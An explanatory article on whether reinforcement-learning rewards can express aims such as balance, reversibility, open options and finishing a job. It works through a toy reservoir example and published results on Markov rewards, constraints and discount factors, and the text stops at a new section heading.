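# Can AI systems be trained to prioritise resilience over speed? Rewards for balance, reversibility and open options

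## What an optimising system is given, and three ways an aim can be non-accumulative

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by giving each result a numerical score and adjusting the program so that higher scores become more likely. Researchers use the method for robots and game-playing programs, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the basis of modern reasoning language models. Training typically aims for a high running total, which grows when the program gets more of whatever the score measures. People often have a different kind of aim for a capable system. They may want it to keep a quantity in balance, avoid irreversible damage, leave choices open, or finish a job and stop. Whether a designer can write such aims down, and whether a system then learns them, depends on what the system receives.

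### Rewards, returns and a reservoir

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves from one state to another and gives back a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total of all rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1.

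return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose an agent runs a reservoir that holds at most 10 units of water and starts with 6. Each week 2 units flow in, except in dry spells, when none do. The agent releases between 0 and 4 whole units a week to farms downstream, and its only reward is one point per unit released. If the level is below 3 at the end of a week, the fish in the reservoir die out, and refilling it does not bring them back. The state therefore has to include both the water level and whether the fish are alive, because a refilled reservoir can have the same level with or without fish.

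With γ = 0.9 and no dry spells, releasing 2 units every week for ever earns 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 points. The highest possible return is 25.42, which the agent gets by releasing 4 units a week for three weeks, emptying the reservoir, and then releasing the 2 units that arrive each week. The fish die in the second week. The best schedule that spares them (4 units, then 3, then 2 a week) earns 22.9. Sparing the fish therefore lowers the return by 2.52 points, and the reward includes nothing to offset the loss. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the general case, in which an objective that covers one aspect of the environment implies indifference to the rest, and an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

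Discounting explains only why the agent hurries. If γ is 1, delay doesn't reduce the reward. Over 52 weeks, the agent can release at most 110 units, made up of the 6 it began with and the 104 that flow in. Keeping the fish alive means leaving 3 units in the reservoir, which lowers the total to 107. The agent no longer gains by draining the reservoir early, but it still has to end with an empty reservoir to get the highest total.

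Agents rarely calculate such schedules explicitly. In policy gradient methods, a common family, the agent runs its current policy many times and the training procedure compares each run's return with the average. It then adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make actions from better-than-average runs more likely, and repeats the process. Runs that happen to release more water score higher, so the policy shifts towards draining the reservoir even though nobody instructed the agent to do so.

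The training of language models has the same parts. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the model as the agent and an external evaluator as the environment. The evaluator is usually a second model trained to imitate human judgements. Developers commonly set the discount factor to 1, according to *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025). A reward late in an answer then counts as much as an early one, but training still favours a higher total reward.

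The use of a single number for every purpose rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton proposed that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of some number received over time, where "expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this holds only for preferences that meet certain conditions.

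### Where "more" enters

An objective is non-accumulative if getting ever more of something does not serve it. The term is ambiguous because a designer makes several separate decisions, any of which can introduce a preference for more. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare goals to sentences. Single rewards are the smallest parts, and a rule of composition combines them into a value that ranks policies. The designer therefore decides what each reward counts and, separately, how rewards combine. A third decision is whether the agent must take the top-ranked option or can settle for a good one.

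A reward of one point per unit of water released measures a quantity that can keep growing, so 4 units always beat 3. A reward of one point for each week in which the water level ends between 5 and 8 measures a condition, and extra water within that range earns nothing. The aim is therefore non-accumulative for water but still accumulates weeks. An agent that maximises its total points gains from every further week in the range and from preventing anything that would end the run.

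Hashimoto, Stedinger and Loucks (1982) studied a real version of this choice in *Reliability, Resiliency, and Vulnerability Criteria For Water Resource System Performance Evaluation*. They computed the best release policies for a small irrigation reservoir with a summer target of 45 million cubic metres. The loss was zero whenever the release met the target, so releasing more brought no benefit. Otherwise the loss was the missing fraction of the target, raised to a power β. With β = 1, one summer that falls short by half gives a loss of 0.5, the same as two summers that each fall short by a quarter. With β = 2, the one bad summer gives a loss of 0.25 and the two mild ones 0.125 together, so the best policy is to hold water back while there is enough, as a hedge against a worse year. With β = 0.5, the one bad summer gives the smaller loss (about 0.71 against 1), and the best policy is sometimes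 to release nothing once a shortfall is unavoidable.

Over 10,000 simulated years, the policy for β = 1 met the target in 87 per cent of summers and the policy for β = 2 in only 62 per cent, but the worst deficit in a run of bad years was on average smallest with β = 2. All of these policies minimised a long-run average loss, so they were ordinary optimisers working on a sum, and only the quantity they counted had a ceiling.

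The rule for combining rewards can change while the rewards stay the same. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, replace the sum with a minimum, a maximum, a mean or a measure of variation. Their method works because a program can compute many such scores one reward at a time, just as it computes a sum. The discounted sum of a sequence is its first reward plus γ times the discounted sum of the rest. The discounted maximum is the larger of the first reward and γ times the discounted maximum of the rest. A mean needs two running numbers, a count and a total. Standard learning algorithms are built on this step-by-step structure, so Tang and colleagues could keep the algorithms and change the update inside them.

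The rule's effect on behaviour is easiest to see in a drought. In this example, the reservoir is full, at 10 units, with four dry weeks ahead, and we judge three plans over those weeks alone.

| Plan | Weekly releases | Total | Smallest week | Final level | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4, 4, 2, 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| Even | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | dead |
| Guarded | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 | 3 | alive |

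A sum ranks the fast plan first. A rule that scores each plan by its smallest weekly release ranks the even plan first, as does one that favours the least variation. The farms do better under the even plan, but the fish still die because the smallest-release rule measures the water released, not the water level. Of these rules, only a constraint saves the fish. Under it, the agent releases as much water as possible without letting the level end any week below 3. The guarded plan releases the 7 units that this limit allows. The agent still maximises a total within the limit.

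Scoring by the minimum can also make an agent's best action depend on rewards it has already received. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) demonstrates this with an agent that maximises the expected minimum reward in an environment with some randomness. In the reservoir example, a week with no release sets the minimum at 0 and no later week can raise it, so rationing the remaining water gains nothing. After a week with a release of 2 units, rationing still matters. The agent can't tell which situation it is in from the water level alone. The paper therefore adds a record of past rewards to the state, and this record stays small for the objectives it considers.

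Giving up the sum does not make an agent careful either. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) scores an agent by its highest single reward. The paper applies this to drug discovery, where a search succeeds if it finds one excellent molecule, whatever else it finds. An agent scored this way on water would open the gates fully once and collect its 4 points. After that, nothing that happened to the reservoir or the fish would change its score.

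The last way is to change how the agent chooses. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, an idea that Abel and Ho trace to Herbert Simon's work of 1956. If the threshold is 7 units of water over the drought, the fast, even and guarded plans all pass. The agent no longer has to drain the reservoir for the last 3 units, but nothing steers it away from doing so. It still adds up water and compares the total with the threshold. Dynamic programming, the standard technique for solving a long problem step by step, works for constrained goals, but Abel and Ho list its use for satisficing goals as unknown.

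### Withstanding a shock and returning from one

Resilience is a system's capacity to absorb a disturbance and keep working or recover. A system can be good at withstanding disturbances but slow to return to its earlier state after them, or the reverse. The ecologist C. S. Holling made this distinction central to the field. His paper *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) uses "resilience" for the ability to absorb change and persist, and "stability" for the ability to return to equilibrium quickly and with little fluctuation. In the fir forests of eastern Canada, the spruce budworm, an insect, is very rare for decades and then breaks out and destroys mature trees. The forest has little stability in Holling's sense, but it has persisted through six outbreaks since the early 1700s, and the outbreaks renew it.

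By contrast, the annual catch of lake trout in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the fish were close to extinction. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built. Holling argues that decades of fishing had already reduced the population's ability to withstand a shock, with no obvious sign of trouble, and that something else would have set off the collapse if the lamprey had not. The reservoir's fish rule is a crude version of what he calls an extinction threshold, a density below which a population dies out because, for instance, too few animals find mates.

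Researchers have never settled on one meaning of "resilience". Ludwig, Walker and Holling (1997), in *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience*, warn of two conflicting definitions. Some ecologists measure how fast a system returns to equilibrium, which makes sense for small displacements near that equilibrium. Ludwig and colleagues look instead at the boundary beyond which the system does not return. They give the example of a raft with a load on top. As the load grows, smaller movements by the passengers can tip the raft, and it may flip with little warning. Hashimoto and colleagues also measure speed, defining "resiliency" as the chance that a system in failure recovers in the next time step. They measure the severity of failures separately.

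The definition a designer chooses affects which agent looks better. Suppose one agent holds the reservoir at 4 units and corrects any small dip within a week, while another's level varies between 7 and 10 and takes weeks to settle. The first is better when measured by speed of return. But if the inflow stops while both keep releasing 2 units a week, the first reservoir falls to 2 after one week and loses its fish. The second can go two weeks without inflow and keep its fish, even if it starts at its lowest level.

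### Four aims for one reservoir

Someone who wants this reservoir run for resilience would have to specify four aims:

- Hold the level between 5 and 8, in wet weeks and dry ones.
- Never let a week end below 3, because no later action brings the fish back.
- Keep options open, so that next season people can still choose between irrigation, fishing and flood protection.
- Stop when the job is done. If the farms have ordered 30 units for the season, the agent delivers 30 and looks for nothing further to do.

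None of these follows from the others. A reward for keeping the level between 5 and 8 is zero at both level 4 and level 2, although the reservoir can recover from level 4 but not from level 2. A full reservoir keeps the most irrigation choices open but leaves no room to catch a flood. Holling recommends keeping options open because managers do not know which disturbance will come, but a reward for water already released does not measure the choices that remain. Stopping can also upset the balance. If the agent closes the gates at level 6 after the last delivery and does nothing more, the weekly inflow pushes the water above the range in the second week.

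## Checking whether a reward function can express the aim

Before training starts, a designer can check whether any reward could express an aim. The usual kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. One point per unit of water released is a Markov reward. So is one point for each week that ends with the level between 5 and 8, because the state includes the level. Whether a Markov reward can express the other three aims depends on what "express" means.

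### One best policy, or a ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish two senses in which a reward function can express an aim. In the weaker sense, it does so if the policy the designer wants earns the highest return. Such a reward function always exists for a policy that picks one fixed action in each state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the wanted action and −1 for any other, so the wanted policy never receives a negative reward.

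The recipe has little practical use, since anyone who can fill in the right action for every state has already solved the problem. It also fails for some groups of policies. Suppose the farms will accept 1 unit in every state or 2 units in every state, but not a mixture. If both steady policies earn the highest possible return, both releases are best in every state, and a policy that switches between them does equally well. So no Markov reward can make only the two steady policies optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent told to "always go in the same direction".

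In the stronger sense, a reward expresses an aim if it ranks every pair of policies as the designer would. Skalse and Abate prefer this definition because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy. The reward also has to compare the imperfect policies that training produces along the way.

In the reservoir example, a reward function can satisfy one meaning without satisfying the other. With steady inflow and γ = 0.9, draining the reservoir gained the agent 2.52 points. A single penalty of 3 points when the fish die outweighs that gain, so the best policy now spares the fish and earns 22.9 points, compared with 22.72 for draining. But a cautious policy that releases 2 units every week also spares the fish, and it earns only 20. Training that compares the cautious policy with the draining one therefore moves the agent towards draining.

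A larger penalty only postpones the problem. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a policy spares the fish for 59 weeks, then starts draining the reservoir in the 60th. Discounting shrinks the penalty to about 0.2 points, so this policy earns about 22.7 and still ranks above the cautious one. The same happens with any finite penalty if the draining starts late enough.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues established an early result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). As Abel and Ho recount, the team divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and looked for a Markov reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every unacceptable one. For some environments, they found a division for which no such reward exists.

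Bowling and colleagues describe two sorts of counterexample from that work. In one, the right action in one state depends on what the policy does in another, as with the steady releases. In the other, whether a policy is acceptable depends on what it would do in a state it never reaches. Such states matter for resilience. If the training environment has no dry spells, a policy that would ration water in a drought gets the same reward as an otherwise identical one that would open the gates, whichever events in that environment are rewarded.

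### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce one history or another. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

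- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ. The factor can depend on the step but not on the histories.

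Preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some reward and discount factor reproduce them through the usual recursion:

value of (step, then history) = reward for step + γ × value of history

If only the first four conditions hold, a reward still exists. It is the increase in value that a step brings, given everything that came before. Computing it can require a complete memory of the past, unless the fifth condition also holds.

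Aims that involve safety limits often break these conditions. Suppose the designer wants as much water as possible with at most a 10 per cent chance that the fish die. In the four-week drought, the guarded plan delivered 7 units and spared the fish, while the fast plan delivered 10 and killed them. The guarded plan is better because the fast plan breaks the limit. But a lottery that follows the guarded plan nine times in ten and the fast plan once in ten stays within the limit and delivers 7.3 units on average, so it beats the guarded plan. This violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example.

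An absolute ban violates continuity. If no amount of water justifies any chance of killing the fish, no lottery that includes their death can be exactly as good as keeping the gates shut. An ordinary penalty always has a break-even point. With a penalty of 100 points and no discounting, for example, the agent will accept up to a 3 per cent chance of killing the fish in return for 3 more units of water.

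In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw attention to completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values, such as happiness and justice, that may have no common measure. A reward function can't leave such a comparison open. Anyone who writes a single reward for the reservoir sets an exchange rate between irrigation and fish, even if the people affected don't believe there is one.

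### Several aims reduce only to a weighted sum

Suppose a designer writes one reward for water and another for fish, and wants to rank policies by their returns on both. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward with the same states, actions and discount factor gives the designer's ranking, then a weighted sum of the two original rewards gives it too.

This is because returns are linear. A policy's expected return is a sum over every action in every state. Each term is the reward for that action in that state, multiplied by how often the policy takes it there, with later occasions counted for less. If the combined return depends on the policy only through the water return and the fish return, it has to be a weighted sum of the two. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into those of a group.

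Skalse and Abate show that this rules out four natural ways of combining aims, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy already meets:

- A **lexicographic** rule compares policies on the most important aim and uses the next one only to break ties.
- A **max-min** rule judges each policy by the lowest of its returns.
- A **threshold** rule counts how many returns reach a required level.
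- A **constrained** rule maximises one return among the policies whose other return reaches a required level.

The theorem limits how long-run totals combine, but the designer can still choose the reward at each step. The irrigation study by Hashimoto and colleagues could square each summer's shortfall because each loss depended on that summer alone. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) similarly leaves any nonlinear effects to the individual terms and assumes a weighted sum, partly because such sums are easier to compute with and interpret. This approach can reward holding a level, since a term can peak in the middle of a range, but it can't give the fish absolute priority over the farms.

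Aims can also differ in how quickly their value fades. Farms may need water this month, while fishery managers plan over decades. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the difficulty of combining such aims with an agent that can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values.

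| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it plays forever and gets the worst result in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Pitis requires that preferences follow expected utility, that tomorrow's choice agree with today's plan, and that options rank equally overall whenever they rank equally on every separate aim. Under two further technical conditions, no Markov combination of aims with different discount factors meets all three requirements.

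The remedy is for the agent to track one extra number per aim, a weight that it multiplies by that aim's own discount factor after each step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The drawback of this consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis suggests letting the early weights fade at a rate the designer chooses. In an example where preferences change over ten steps, one such rate gives a plan that scores 3.105 out of a possible 3.200 by the first day's preferences, and later preferences gradually take over. The mathematics doesn't determine how much influence each period should have.

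### Caution about the total return

Someone who wants resilience may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a curve that flattens as the total rises, so each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate examined whether a designer could build such a curve into a Markov reward.

They prove that it's impossible when γ is at least 0.5. If two rewards put all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A flattening curve keeps sequences in the same order, so the theorem applies to it. Multiplying all returns by a positive constant and shifting them doesn't change which gambles the agent accepts, so the new reward adds no caution.

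The proof depends on how closely spaced the possible returns are. With γ = 0.5 and a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, the return can be any number from 0 to 2, because the rewards work like the digits of a binary fraction. With so many possible returns, many different sequences tie. Two reward functions that agree on all these ties can differ only by a scale and a shift.

When an aim penalises variance, the best policy can depend on remembering past rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy scores higher, but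 the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

The theorem covers every sequence one could write down, including those that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for environments that branch like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. The state then reveals the whole past, so a designer who knows the environment in detail can build the curve into the reward, but the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the result holds for values of γ below 0.5, which designers rarely use.

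A reward function can still make an agent cautious about each step, as squaring the shortfalls did in the irrigation study. To make an agent cautious about its total reward, a designer has to change the state or use an algorithm built for risk-averse agents.

### Aims about what the agent could do

An agent told to "always be able to return to the start" must keep a way back open, even if it never uses it. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition rule, which determines what each action leads to. For example, an agent could receive 1 point for reaching a goal and lose 1 for entering any state from which it can't reach the start.

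Skalse and Abate prove in their third theorem that, in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal reward does. They also prove that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward doesn't actually depend on the environment. A designer who knows the transition rule can work out which states have no way back and penalise them, but the states that need penalties differ between environments.

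The reservoir starts at a level of 6 units with the fish alive. The agent can't return to that state once the fish are dead, so a penalty for entering any state with dead fish would express the aim. At a reservoir with a hatchery that restocks the fish, the same reward would penalise a loss that people can reverse. At a third reservoir, a level below 4 might let silt block the outlet permanently, and the reward would not penalise that irreversible loss.

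This matters less the better the designer knows the environment. For a small simulation, a program can search for every state with no way back. But Skalse and Abate argue that reinforcement learning is meant for environments nobody has mapped, where listing the states by hand defeats the purpose. They add that modal aims may work better when a simulation is slightly wrong. An agent that avoids states close to danger, and not only the dangerous states themselves, has a margin for error.

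Skalse and Abate also sketch a way to learn modal aims, which they have not built or tested. While the agent learns its main task, it also estimates how well it could return to the start if it tried. Training multiplies the task reward by a number that is zero when return is impossible. The method therefore needs an algorithm that can learn about one policy, returning to the start, while the agent follows another. They warn that an agent pursuing its main task may rarely visit the states where it could learn about returning.

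Multiplying also causes a problem when task rewards are negative. If the agent loses 1 point at every step, cutting off its return reduces that loss to zero, so the formula rewards it for doing so. Subtracting a penalty avoids this. Skalse and Abate use subtraction for the related instruction never to enter a state from which the agent could quickly reach an unsafe one. With a discount factor of 0.7 for the danger, the penalty is 1 point for a one-off disaster one step away and 0.24 points for one five steps away. Other researchers have built and tested penalties for making states unreachable, and Skalse and Abate count these as solutions to certain modal tasks.

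### Adding memory to the state

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* uses the record of past rewards as part of a general method for turning non-cumulative aims into cumulative ones. The designer chooses a score for the whole run, such as its smallest reward, and at each step the agent receives the change in that score as its new reward.

new reward = score after this step − score before this step

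Suppose the original rewards are 5, 3 and 7, and the score is their minimum.

| Original reward | Minimum so far | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |

The new rewards add up to 3, the minimum of the original rewards. The state has to include the minimum so far, because the new reward for an original reward of 3 depends on it. With that number added, an agent that maximises the expected sum of the new rewards also maximises the expected minimum of the original ones, so standard algorithms work unchanged, even in environments with randomness.

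The same method can describe a finished job. If the score is the amount of water delivered, capped at 30 units, the state must include a count of the units delivered. An agent that has delivered 29 units and then releases 4 more receives 1 point. Every later release scores 0.

A two-step example in the paper shows how much the record helps. The agent first receives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. It then chooses between a safe action that gives 0 and a risky one that gives 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. The expected minimum reward is −0.5 if the agent always plays safe and −0.2 if it always takes the risk. With a record of the first reward, the agent can take the risk after a 1 and play safe after a −1, which raises the expected minimum to −0.15.

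The paper also tests the method on larger problems. In a simulated moon landing, one set of agents lost points for their highest speed during the flight, and another set lost points for the square of their speed at every step. The first set consistently found a better balance between keeping speed down and landing well.

Results were less encouraging in a finance test, where agents traded 11 stock-market indices to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. In the training years, the new method reached a ratio of 13.33, compared with 10.51 for a standard approximation. In the later test years, the figures were 0.51 and 0.53, so expressing the aim exactly brought no benefit on new data. The paper also reports that learning was slow at first on some problems with hundreds of steps. For an arbitrary score, the record may have to contain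 every past reward.

Some aims depend on a sequence of stages. A reward machine is a small program that tracks the current stage and rewards the agent accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes an office task that gives 1, 2 and 10 points for subtasks completed in the right order. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), classical reward machines can't represent rewards that vary at random. That paper extends them to do so.

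Memory does not help with every aim. A 10 per cent limit on the chance of killing the fish applies to the average over many runs, so a single run can't be scored against it. The theorem about weighted sums also applies to the enlarged state. A record of the past also doesn't show which states the agent could still reach.

### Changing how rewards combine

With recursive reward aggregation, the method of Tang and colleagues, the designer doesn't have to rewrite the rewards or enlarge the state, but can also choose the wrong rule for combining rewards.

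Tang and colleagues tried several rules for combining rewards in a simulated moon landing. Agents that maximised the discounted sum learned to land smoothly. Agents that maximised the smallest reward came down cautiously and avoided sudden changes in thrust. Agents that maximised the sum minus the variance stayed above the surface until the mission ended. Landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either would increase the variance, so these agents avoided both. A designer who penalises variation to get steady behaviour may get an agent that never completes the task.

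They also ran the stock-market test. Over five training runs, their method reached an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 for the memory method and 0.29 for the standard approximation. The standard deviations were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 respectively, so the results overlap heavily and five runs give only weak evidence that their method is better.

The method's step-by-step updates cannot compute the median, which needs more than a fixed amount of memory. In a random environment, whether one averages over chance before or after combining the rewards matters for a minimum, though not for a sum. In the two-step example, the two possible first rewards average to 0, but the expected minimum depends on which one the agent received. Tang and colleagues leave a full study of learning in random environments to later work.

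### Constraints and priorities

A designer can also keep the aims separate and use an algorithm that treats them differently. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for constrained and lexicographic aims. They also cite Miura (2022), who showed that constraints can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies in cases where no single Markov reward can.

Constrained training commonly works by adjusting a penalty. The algorithm increases the weight on the constrained quantity while the policy breaks the limit, and reduces it when the policy is safely within the limit. The objective at any moment is still a weighted sum, but the designer only has to state the limit, because the algorithm finds a weight that suits the environment.

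The designer still has to choose the limit and what it applies to. If the limit applies to an average, the agent can gamble, as in the lottery between the guarded and fast plans. In Skalse and Abate's version, if no policy can meet the limit, the agent ignores the other aim and gets as close to the limit as it can.

A lexicographic rule never trades the first aim for the second. Suppose the fish have priority and dry spells can last any length of time. Every unit of water held back then makes the fish slightly safer, so the agent keeps the gates shut unless the reservoir is about to overflow, and the farms get almost nothing. According to Abel and Ho, this kind of aim is also harder to compute with because dynamic programming does not work for it.

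Skalse and Abate propose a more flexible algorithm for rules whose result changes smoothly with the returns. It would estimate each return separately, combine them with the chosen rule, and adjust the policy to raise the result. A smooth version of the max-min rule is an average that gives much more weight to low returns. For returns of 2 and 4, one setting gives 2.24, while an ordinary average gives 3. The agent would therefore gain most by improving the aim that is doing worst. Skalse and Abate leave developing such algorithms to future work.

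### The specification each aim needs

The table applies these results to the reservoir, with a single return path as the simplest case of keeping options open.

| Aim | In the reservoir | Specification needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a level | End each week between 5 and 8 units | A Markov reward on the present level | Choosing the range and the cost of leaving it |
| Never fall below a floor | Never end a week below 3 units | A constraint or a lexicographic priority | A penalty can make the best policy safe but still misrank imperfect ones |
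| Keep a return path | Stay able to get back to 6 units with live fish | A modal reward, or a list of penalised states in a known environment | Finding out which states have no way back |
| Do enough | Deliver 30 units | A capped total, with the amount delivered added to the state | The agent gains nothing from further releases but has no reason to avoid them |

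## Setting the weight of the future against speed

A designer who keeps an ordinary summed reward can still make an agent more or less careful by changing how much later rewards count, mainly through the discount factor. Deadlines and penalties for each step have similar effects.

### Draining or sustaining

In the reservoir described so far, an agent that has released all the stored water can still release each week's inflow. Suppose that emptying a second reservoir ruins it permanently. Draining it earns the agent 10 points a week for three weeks and then nothing, while a sustained release earns 4 points a week for ever.

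return from draining = 10 + 10γ + 10γ²

return from sustaining = 4 ÷ (1 − γ)

The two are equal when γ³ = 0.6, which makes γ about 0.843.

| γ | Draining | Sustaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 400 |

These figures assume weekly steps. An agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.9 multiplies the value of a reward a week away by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, and would drain the reservoir. Matching a weekly factor of 0.843 requires a daily factor of about 0.976.

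### Paying for a buffer

Disturbances give the agent another reason to hold water back. Suppose that running lean, with little water in reserve, earns 5 points a week but carries a 5 per cent weekly chance of a collapse that ends all later reward. Keeping a buffer earns 4 points a week with no risk. The return from running lean is 5 ÷ (1 − 0.95γ), because a later reward arrives only if the reservoir has survived until then. The two policies earn the same return at γ = 0.833. With γ = 0.8, running lean earns 20.8 points and the buffer 20. With γ = 0.9, running lean earns 34.5 and the buffer 40, so the discounted sum of rewards favours the buffer without any special term for resilience.

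A lean week gains 1 point but carries a 5 per cent risk of a collapse that ends all later reward. It is worthwhile only if that later reward, discounted to today, is less than 20 points. When collapse is rarer, the agent has to be more patient to turn down a lean week. The two choices are equal at a discount factor of γ = 0.962 if the risk is 1 per cent, and at γ = 0.996 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Under a summed reward, resilience counts only as protection for later reward. Suppose engineers can restore the reservoir after a collapse. A lean reservoir runs for 20 weeks on average and earns 100 points before it fails. If repairs take less than five weeks on average, running lean earns more than 4 points a week over the whole cycle of operation and repair, so it is better even without discounting.

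### Deadlines and penalties for each step

A deadline removes all reward after it. Suppose an agent that doesn't discount future reward chooses each week, for 52 weeks, between running lean and keeping the buffer. Its best plan is to keep the buffer for 47 weeks and run lean for the last five, when the reward still to come falls below 20 points. A final reward of more than 20 points for handing over a working reservoir would remove the incentive to switch.

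A fixed penalty for each step doesn't change which policy is best if the run never ends, because every policy incurs it forever. It matters when the agent can end the run by finishing a job. In the original reservoir, delivering 30 units takes 12 weeks if the agent empties the reservoir and 14 if it spares the fish. With no discounting and a penalty of 3 points for killing the fish, any weekly penalty above 1.5 points means the agent scores higher by killing them. If a failure also ends the run, a step penalty can even make the agent score higher by failing early.

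### When optimal, sustainable and safe disagree

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018) studied this trade-off in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, using a model with a tipping point. The environment is either prosperous or degraded. In the prosperous state, low pressure on the environment gives a certain reward r_l. High pressure gives a larger reward r_h, but with probability δ the environment collapses and that step gives no reward. The degraded state gives no reward, and under low pressure the environment recovers with probability ρ at each step.

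They compare a risky policy, which applies high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous, with a cautious policy that always applies low pressure. A policy's value in a state is its expected discounted return, scaled so that earning r_l at every step has value r_l. They then apply three tests:

- A policy is **optimal** if no other policy has a higher value in any state.
- It is **sustainable** if every state it eventually visits has at least a chosen minimum value, r_min.
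- It is **safe** if it eventually stays in the prosperous state.

The two policies have equal value when

r_h(1 − δ)(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) = r_l(1 − γ(1 − δ − ρ)).

The risky policy is optimal when the left side is larger. With the rewards and risk from the buffer example and no recovery, the two policies tie at γ = 0.789 instead of 0.833, because here the agent receives no reward in the step when the collapse happens.

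Barfuss and colleagues illustrate the model with r_l at half of r_h, r_min at 0.3 of r_h, and a recovery probability of 0.2. If the chance of collapse is 10 per cent, their formulas give these results for the risky policy, with values as fractions of r_h:

| γ | Value when prosperous | Value when degraded | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.25 | yes | no | no |
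| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.44 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |

More patience makes the risky policy sustainable, because the degraded state now counts as a temporary period before conditions improve, but it does not make the policy safe. Even at γ = 1, the risky policy remains optimal as long as the chance of collapse is below about 14 per cent. If r_l is below r_min, the cautious policy is safe but not sustainable, because it leaves people with too little.

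When Barfuss and colleagues varied all five parameters evenly between 0 and 1, the three tests pointed to the same policy in about 45 per cent of cases. In the most common type of disagreement, the optimal policy was neither sustainable nor safe. Both results depend on the even spread, which real environments may not match.

They also applied the model to real systems, using rough timescales. For farmland that takes about 100 years to degrade and 300 to recover, the optimal policy is very likely to be the risky one, and neither sustainable nor safe. For the climate, the cautious policy is the better choice on all three tests if collapse would come within about 20 years. If it would take 50 years or more, the risky policy is likely to be optimal, but the cautious one is still better on the other two tests. They suggest, as one remedy, maximising welfare only among policies that are both safe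 and sustainable.

### Average reward, and discount factors near 1

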